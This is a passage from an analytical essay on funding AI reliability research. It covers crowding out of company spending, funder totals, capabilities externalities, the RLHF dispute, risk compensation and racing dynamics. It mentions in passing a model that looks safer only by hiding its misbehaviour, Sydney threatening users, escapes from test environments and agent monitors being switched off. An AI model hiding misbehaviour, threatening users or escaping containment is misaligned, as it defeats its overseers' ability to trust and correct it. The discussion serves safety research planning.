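| Companies in other countries | 7 | 2 |
| US industries or the whole US economy | 9 | 2 |
| Industries or economies elsewhere | 5 | 0 |

Studies using company data find that public funding replaces company spending much more often than studies using industry data do. David and colleagues give two reasons to be wary of the industry figures. A promising new technology attracts public and private money at the same time, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. Public money can also push up researchers' pay, which raises company research spending without producing more research. David and colleagues also warn that the programmes differed too much for the tally to settle the question.

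The starkest case of crowding out comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US federal agencies give research grants to small firms. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, describes a study of 513 firms from the early 1990s. Firms that do more research win more grants, so comparing winners with losers would make the grants look effective even if they had no effect. Wallsten avoided this problem by using the size of each agency's grant budget. Agencies have to spend the whole budget, so a firm whose work suits an agency with a large one wins more grants for reasons unrelated to the firm's own plans.

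Each award of about $500,000 was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending, so the estimate of c was slightly above 1. But only publicly traded firms had to disclose their research budgets, which left 81 observations. The published t-statistic implies a 95% interval for c from about 0.2 to 2.0, so the data are consistent with both mild and complete crowding out.

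Wallsten blames the way officials chose projects. Their guidelines were to look for technical merit and commercial promise, as private investors do. Officials who use those criteria will often pick projects that somebody else would have financed. Members of Congress then cited the projects' commercial success as proof that the programme worked.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the same programme at the US Department of Energy and reached a more favourable conclusion. Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there would be. Firms that narrowly won were therefore much like those that narrowly lost, so any later difference was probably due to the grant. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, a rise that the National Academies put at nine percentage points.

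Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found that an early award of up to $150,000 raised firms' employment by about 19% and their revenue by 15%. Winners also produced more patents, though estimates of the increase range from at least 30% to about 250%. Young firms benefited most, and the effect on patents was 20% smaller for each award a firm had already won.

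Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears when we separate the awards by stage. Wallsten looked at second-stage awards, which pay for development after a first round of testing. Howell also found little benefit from those, even though they were worth up to $1 million. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40% of the early winners never applied for a second award, and the firms that did apply tended to be weaker. Howell measured what firms achieved instead of what they spent on research, so the results show that early grants made a difference but don't give a value for c.

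A grant to a leading AI developer looks much more like Wallsten's case, because a company as large as Anthropic doesn't need a foundation's help to pay for a project it wants. A new non-profit with three staff and a plan for testing agents is closer to Howell's young energy firms, although it may never have a product that could attract investors after the grant runs out.

Some published averages are more favorable than the results of either study. ITIF (2020), a think tank report written to debunk the idea of crowding out, cites an OECD estimate that each dollar given to firms leads to $1.70 of research in total, which would make c −0.7. For research in universities and government laboratories, it reports that most studies find between $0.10 and $0.30 of extra private spending per public dollar, or a c of −0.1 to −0.3. These averages are unsuitable for planning AI funding because an average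 over many industries can hide projects that companies would have paid for in full.

### When governments paid universities

Most outside reliability research happens in universities and non-profits, so public medical research may be the best comparison. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and company patents between 1980 and 2012.

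Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until its money runs out. Applications just above and below the cutoff are of similar quality, so luck largely decides which ones get funded. If a research area has 20 applications near the cutoff, about ten would typically be funded, so an area that gets 13 has received a windfall of about three grants. Azoulay and colleagues tested whether companies patented more in areas that received these windfalls.

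Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. They counted all company patents on related science, including those that didn't cite the funded research, so the total would have risen by less or fallen if companies had dropped their own projects because of the grants. About half of the extra patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, so a study that counted only patents on the grant's disease would have missed them.

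Ouellette (2018) reviews this work in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* and stresses that it found no measurable crowding out, but notes that the patents' value to society could be much higher or lower than the estimates.

The finding applies better to basic questions, such as why models give different answers to the same request, than to problems companies are already working on. A drug company often needs years to turn a discovery about cells into a medicine, and a patent then protects its investment. In AI, a university and a company can be working on the same fault at the same time, so outside funding is more likely to replace company spending.

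The benefits may also come too late. David and colleagues discuss work by Andrew Toole, who found that drug companies increased their own research by about 5% for every 10% increase in the stock of public basic research, but only after six to eight years. AI companies replace their models several times in that period.

### Paying more for the same researchers

Even if companies don't cut their budgets, a grant can buy less research than it seems to. Most research money goes on salaries, and it takes years to train new scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the money buys may be 30% to 50% too high.

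On those figures, an apparent $10 million increase in research is worth between $6.7 million and $7.7 million. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that receive no grants, so some of them do less of it. A study of their budgets alone could miss this, because a company might spend the same amount but employ fewer people.

Other evidence suggests that government funding adds to company spending. Enrico Moretti and colleagues, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, used changes in defence budgets to study research spending across OECD countries and French companies. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research, and companies hired more researchers and paid them more.

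AI safety probably has Goolsbee's problem in the short run, because few people can do advanced work on large models and companies compete hard for them. A foundation that hires a researcher away from a company's reliability team may add almost nothing. Paying a physicist or a software tester to move into the field does add a person, and some funders now do this. For example, BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, offers career-transition grants of up to $200,000.

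### Who spends what on AI safety?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most recent figures for charitable funding. Manifund is a funding platform and one of the 13 funders it lists, and it describes many of the figures as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Two funds in 2025; all catastrophic risks in 2026 |
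| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | "AI resilience", including biological and cyber defence |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly other donors' money that it directs |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The 2026 figure is a ceiling for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Money pooled from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
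| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Varies |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The totals count some money twice because funders give to each other, though Manifund thinks this makes little difference. The apparent tripling is less certain, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks of all kinds, and the 2026 grants Manifund could identify by November came to roughly $530 million. The OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it's debatable whether it counts as an outside funder.

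None of the totals separates out reliability. They include training courses, policy work and research on whether AI systems could have welfare, and most of the funders care more about catastrophe than about everyday errors. A funder therefore can't conclude from $1.85 billion that reliability research has plenty of charitable money. (Nor does the sum look large next to the share of national output that Jones's model would justify.)

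Government money is harder to add up. AI Forge, run by the US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on robustness, control and related topics through one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, but the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the money isn't all public.

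There seems to be no comparable public total for companies' own safety work, the figure that matters most for crowding out. Companies would also struggle to agree on what to count. An engineer who reduces hallucinations might be on the product budget at one company and the safety budget at another. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy gives some idea of the scale. At an assumed $500,000 each, those engineers would cost $75 million a year. Manifund expects eight of its 13 funders to give less than that in 2026.

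Companies also pay for some outside research. Leading developers and charities put over $10 million into the AI Safety Fund from late 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund thinks the fund is now winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

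Many projects combine charitable grants with company support. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, had both charitable grants and computing credits from OpenAI and Google for a critical study that covered those companies' products. The grants may have attracted extra company support (crowding in), but if each company sets aside a fixed amount of credits for academics, the Princeton team's share would otherwise have gone to another project. Credits also cost a company less than their list price, so a grant that attracts $100,000 of them raises company spending by less than that.

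Outside funders can also crowd each other out. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of one non-profit. A small donor's gift to such an organisation may only reduce what a large donor gives the next year. In that case, c would be high even if no AI company did anything similar.

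### Estimating c before making a grant

A funder can't observe c in advance but can ask questions that narrow it down.

| Question | Answer that suggests a high c | Answer that suggests a low c |
|---|---|---|
| Could one company earn more from the result than it costs? | Yes, by selling a better product | No, because rivals or bystanders get most of the benefit |
| Are companies hiring or publishing on this topic? | Several are | None seems to be |
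| What would the researchers do without the grant? | The same work at an AI company | Work in another field |
| Could a company do the work credibly itself? | Yes, as with a filter for its own chatbot | No, as with an independent test |
| Would another donor pay? | One is already considering it | Others have turned it down |

Asking applicants whether they need the money isn't enough. Wallsten points out that a firm hoping for another grant has little reason to say it could have managed without the last one. Company staff may be more candid about their work, especially if the funder promises confidentiality, but they can't always predict their employer's next budget.

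Wallsten's alternative is to follow up applicants who narrowly missed out on funding. If many of them find the money elsewhere, the winners could probably have done so too. AI safety funders already have applicants they could track this way. In a grantmaking.ai funding round that ended in July 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 projects received money. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round, and checking on them a year later would be cheap.

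The answer would still be rough. If a funder traced 20 near-misses and found that six had gone ahead with other money, its best guess would be that 30% of its grants replace somebody else's money, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. The check would also miss any company that did the same research in secret.

For a single grant, such as $1 million to test whether agents behave consistently, the funder can estimate the probability of each action a company might take.

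| Company's response | c | Cautious funder's estimate | Sceptical funder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops $1 million of similar work | 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Spends $1 million more, using the new test | −1 | 10% | 5% |
| Average c | | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Research added | | $700,000 | $350,000 |

Both sets of guesses are defensible, but the grant is twice as valuable under one as under the other. The funder would also need to know whether a company that "changes nothing" is ignoring the problem or already solving it. If the company is already solving it, the grant only brings the solution sooner.

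Some funders try to set c through the terms of the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize for AI companies that let each other's experts inspect their security. Jaan Tallinn, its main donor, will give at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. For those funders, c looks like −0.5. But if Tallinn would otherwise have given the matching money to a different AI safety project, c is still −0.5 for the prize but 0 for the field as a whole.

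An estimate of c can also go out of date before the project ends. After the break-ins of July 2026, for example, Anthropic quickly built its own system for blocking escapes from test environments. If a funder had approved a two-year grant for similar work in June, reasonably expecting little competition, their estimate of c would have been wrong by the end of the summer.

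## Can reliability research make AI riskier?

A grant that only replaces company spending wastes money. Some researchers worry about a worse outcome, in which reliability research speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI or encourages people to rely on AI too soon.

Reliability research might make AI riskier by making models more capable in general, which critics say happened with training on human preferences. It might also fix the everyday faults that keep a product off the market but not the rare, serious ones, so that it is released with those still in place. There is little evidence that either has caused great harm, but the best-known test for safety research measures only the effect on general capability, so it would not detect harm from wider use.

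### Safety gains without extra capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that intelligence can make an AI system safer or more dangerous. A more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage if a criminal controls it or it pursues the wrong goal. Similarly, a person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the problem with a diagram of three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B beats A on a safety test and matches it on general capability. Model C beats A on both. If a paper reported only the safety scores, B and C could look equally good, but C's extra intelligence may bring new risks. They call that extra intelligence a capabilities externality, meaning a rise in general capability as a side effect of safety research.

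Their criterion is that safety research should improve the safety-capabilities balance by raising safety more than it raises general capability. A researcher measures how much a method improves a safety score, such as accuracy under deliberate attack, and then measures its effect on a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary photographs or points in Atari games. More cautious researchers can look for methods that barely affect capability.

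Many reliability goals combine safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to leave accuracy to others because it is plainly a general capability. A grant to reduce hallucination could therefore produce something like model C, by teaching a model more facts, or something like model B, by teaching it to admit when it doesn't know. The second kind of progress seems possible, since Ren and colleagues found in the MASK study of honesty that simple methods, such as adjusting a model's internal activity, could make models more honest.

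### Spotting unusual images

Anomaly detection is Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example. An image classifier that has learned to recognise dogs and lorries will still label a picture of something it has never seen, and an anomaly detector should flag that picture for a person to check. Researchers score a detector by the chance that it gives an unusual image a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one. This measure, called the AUROC, is 100% for a perfect detector. The Princeton team scored agents' discrimination in the same way.

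Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted classifiers' anomaly detection performance, measured by AUROC, against their accuracy on ImageNet. More accurate classifiers were generally better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher could report progress in anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually comes with half a point of AUROC. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of AUROC only moves the model along the existing trend, while one that adds two points of AUROC and no accuracy makes the model safer than it would otherwise have been.

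The plot shows that methods of the latter kind exist. They are also needed, because the trend suggests that even a perfectly accurate classifier would reach an AUROC of only about 88%.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how AI agents fail, similarly concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Extra training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable, by more than general improvements in capability would predict.

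### Did human feedback speed up AI?

The fiercest dispute about capabilities externalities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences can amount to making it smarter. Other critics say that safety researchers developed the method that made ChatGPT a commercial success, and that ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

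Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argues in its defense that researchers had to put the simple version into practice before they could study its weaknesses or build anything better. Several more ambitious ideas for supervising advanced AI use the same ingredients. Avoiding the method might also have made AI progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up quickly.

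Critics also say that human feedback hides problems, since it trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to the people rating it. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without human feedback, and that companies that lacked it would cover up the same faults with cruder fixes.

Much of the argument is about size. These are the participants' own guesses:

| | Christiano | A leading critic |
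|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Role of human feedback in ChatGPT's success | Modest; imitating good conversations would have worked almost as well | At least half |

Christiano thought that ChatGPT's popularity came mostly from its free, convenient chat window and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. The critic pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which threatened users and was reportedly trained without human feedback, as a sign that a chatbot without such training was barely usable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, so the example doesn't settle how much human feedback mattered.

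Christiano also argued that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it became valuable. One reply was that, by the same reasoning, safety researchers did little good by developing it early. Christiano answered that an early start let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. When a grant only brings a result forward, a funder likewise has to ask how much good comes from having it earlier.

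Even the critic's estimate is only two to four months, and that is for one of the most commercially important products in the history of AI. A typical reliability grant, such as one for testing whether agents behave consistently, should have a far smaller effect. Christiano guesses that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored whether their work also advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Others think this is too low because safety researchers produce an unusually large share of the field's original ideas. Christiano thinks that safety-minded people have sped up AI mainly when they set out to do so, as when OpenAI trained the large language model GPT-3, and seldom as a by-product of safety research.

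### When better AI means more failures

A method can affect how much people use AI without changing its general capability. Christiano points out that unreliability keeps AI out of many businesses, so almost any research that makes real products more robust will make them more valuable. Supporters of the criterion accept this but don't count it as a rise in capability. They think the effect is small compared with that of direct capability work, and warn that the same reasoning would count against almost any safety work, including public discussion of AI risk.

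Suppose an AI agent handles a million tasks a year and fails at 1% of them. Research halves the failure rate, and businesses respond by giving the agent three times as many tasks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 million | 3 million |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected failures | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected successes | 990,000 | 2,985,000 |

The agent is twice as reliable, but expected failures rise by 50%. This has the same form as Peltzman's argument about riskier driving, with extra tasks in place of extra crashes. When the failure rate halves, total failures rise only if use more than doubles.

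More failures don't have to mean more harm overall. If each success is worth $5 and each failure costs $100, the agent's net benefit rises from $3.95 million a year to about $13.4 million. People may also have done the extra two million tasks before. If they got 1% of them wrong, they made 20,000 mistakes a year, so total failures by people and AI fall from 30,000 to 15,000. In this example, giving the work to the agent reduces total failures whenever people got more than 0.25% of it wrong. The same can happen with robotaxis, where more driverless miles bring more driverless crashes but can still make the roads safer if human drivers would have crashed more often.

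The case for wider use is weaker if the research doesn't make rare disasters less likely. Suppose the agent also has a one-in-a-billion chance per task of causing a disaster. Tripling its use triples the expected number of disasters, however well it now handles routine work. If each disaster cost more than about $4.7 billion, the expected cost of the additional disasters would exceed the extra net benefit of about $9.5 million a year.

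The effect is stronger when common faults are the only thing keeping a product off the market. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that broke something every day. If researchers stopped the breakages but missed a rare fault that could kill a child, their work would put a dangerous robot into people's homes. But if the research also made the deadly fault less likely, it might save lives, especially if the company would have stopped the breakages on its own.

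Reliability can also make people less careful. If an AI system gets 5% of its answers wrong and users catch 80% of the errors, 1% of answers are uncaught errors. If the error rate falls to 2% but users become less careful and catch only 30% of the errors, that share rises to 1.4%. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a related objection, that safety work may create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. They reply that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort, but they agree that researchers should watch for this in future.

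The size of these effects depends on how much more people use AI when it becomes more reliable, and there seems to be no good estimate of that. AI use has also been growing for other reasons, such as falling prices, so a funder should be wary of blaming reliability research for all the growth that follows it.

### Measuring the balance

Whether a method improves safety more than capability can depend on the units. Suppose a method raises a model's score on a safety test from 50% to 60%, and its score on a general test from 90% to 95%. The safety gain is larger in percentage points, but the error rate falls by a fifth on the safety test and by half on the general test.

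| Unit | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety gain ÷ capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Nines | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The method passes in percentage points but fails in the other two units. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a new model with the trend across existing ones, as in the anomaly detection plot. A model above the trend stays above it if they redraw the trend as a curve to fit each new scale. But the trend still depends on which models they include.

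A ratio also ignores how much good the research does. Christiano compares a project that yields one unit of safety and no capability with another that yields ten units of safety and one of capability. The first has an infinite ratio, but Christiano prefers the second. A better score would be

value = safety gain − X × capability gain

where X is the harm from one unit of capability, measured in units of safety. The second project is better whenever X is less than 9. Nobody knows the true value of X, and those who think that faster AI progress is good on balance would make it negative.

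Even with an agreed formula, researchers have to choose what to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that tried to fix ten known faults in models' behaviour. The study checked whether the fixes preserved the models' abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, but acknowledges that the fixes may have harmed abilities it didn't measure. It also didn't test whether they would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

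That study tested for a loss of capability, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about gains. The same tests can detect both, so a company can use them to check that a safety method won't make its product worse, and a cautious funder can check that it won't make the product much more powerful.

Some people apply the criterion without measuring anything. In a published questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers, among other things, how their work improves safety more than general capability and how it might hasten dangerous AI. Hou and Green (2023) filled it in for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, a theoretical paper about aligning the values of individuals, organisations and countries. They wrote that their framework promotes safety more than it hinders it. They had no model to test, so a written answer was probably the best they could do, but almost any author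 could write a similar one. A commenter on the forum post *a note about differential technological development* warns that such reasoning is vague enough to support any conclusion, and that researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good.

Measuring safety gains on current models also favours methods that help now. Christiano expected some successors to human feedback, including debates between AI systems, to start working at about the scale of a small version of GPT-3, but his estimate was off by a factor of about 100. Tests on the models of the time would have shown almost no safety gain from these methods, even if they turn out to be valuable for later systems.

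Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree with researchers who conclude that they need to build more capable models to study the most serious problems. They say there are plenty of neglected problems to work on with existing models, and that the rest of the field will advance capability anyway, so safety researchers can wait and then use the results. Christiano is much less worried about externalities, but he would also rather researchers didn't build bigger models just to reach safety problems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the idea that a well-meaning team should race to build powerful AI first. They doubt any team could keep a large lead, and think the money might do more good if it went to safety research.

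AI systems that do research could make the balance between capability and safety harder to maintain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that they may speed up work on capability more than work on safety, because progress in safety is harder to measure. For example, a model could look safer only because it hides its misbehaviour. If the paper is right, research on how to measure safety could improve the balance even though it doesn't directly make any model safer.

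Funders have begun to use versions of the criterion. One call for proposals excluded projects that would make AI safer mainly by raising its scores on standard tasks. This rule would have excluded model C, but it would have allowed a tool for understanding models even if the tool turned out to be more useful for building powerful AI than for making it safe.

Expert rankings usually leave out externalities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of reliability and security research, and 53 responded. It ranked each area by its importance multiplied by how much progress $10 million could buy. Forecasting the new abilities of larger models came first, though its perfect score for importance came from only three people. One respondent worried that such forecasts would also help developers advance AI's capabilities, which could offset the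 safety benefit, but the ranking could not account for this.

### What if only careful companies adopt it?

A safety method that slows development or makes a model less useful will appeal most to companies that already care about safety. If they adopt it and their rivals don't, they may fall behind, and a reckless company may be the first to build the most dangerous systems.

Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to build advanced AI first. The risk of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company is first and 30% if the reckless one is. A new method would halve the risk for any company that used it.

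| Who uses the method | Chance that the careful company wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 20% |
| The careful company, at no cost to its speed | 50% | 17.5% |
| The careful company, which loses ground | 35% | 21.3% |
| Both companies | 50% | 10% |

The method makes the world more dangerous if it cuts the careful company's chance of winning below 40%. This argument mainly supports rules that apply to every company, and people who make it usually want more money for policy work. It also assumes that the method is a burden to use, but many reliability methods add almost none. Temperature scaling, for example, needs only one extra number. Reckless companies also have customers, so they will probably adopt any method that makes their products sell better.

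*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race weakens safety research. Much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, which does little good unless somebody can delay a model that fails. Racing also leaves researchers less time with each generation of models and draws people and computing power away from safety.

Funders therefore face a choice between research that companies will probably do anyway and research that companies might never use. Customers would want a method that stopped agents from inventing results, so companies will probably develop one without a grant, and businesses will use agents more once it works. Few customers would pay for a method that made an agent refuse any access to their computers beyond what its task required, especially if it also slowed the agent. That method would do well on Hendrycks and Mazeika's criterion, and a grant for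 it would probably add research that nobody else would do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that methods for limiting dangerous abilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Hendrycks and Mazeika include a question about this problem in their questionnaire. They treat a large loss of general capability or economic value as evidence that companies won't use a method unless firm regulations require it.

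A funder can look for problems that companies won't solve and still get results that nobody adopts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers funding for research on the risks that arise when AI agents with different owners interact. The foundation expects market forces to deal with some of these risks and wants to fund work on those that "fall through the gaps". Even if the research succeeds, somebody will have to persuade the agents' owners to use the results.

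Research can make it easier for companies to keep safety features on by reducing the features' drawbacks. If a monitor that catches dangerous actions makes an agent 20% slower, a company racing its competitors may switch it off. Many more companies might leave on a version that makes the agent only 1% slower, even if it catches no more dangerous actions.
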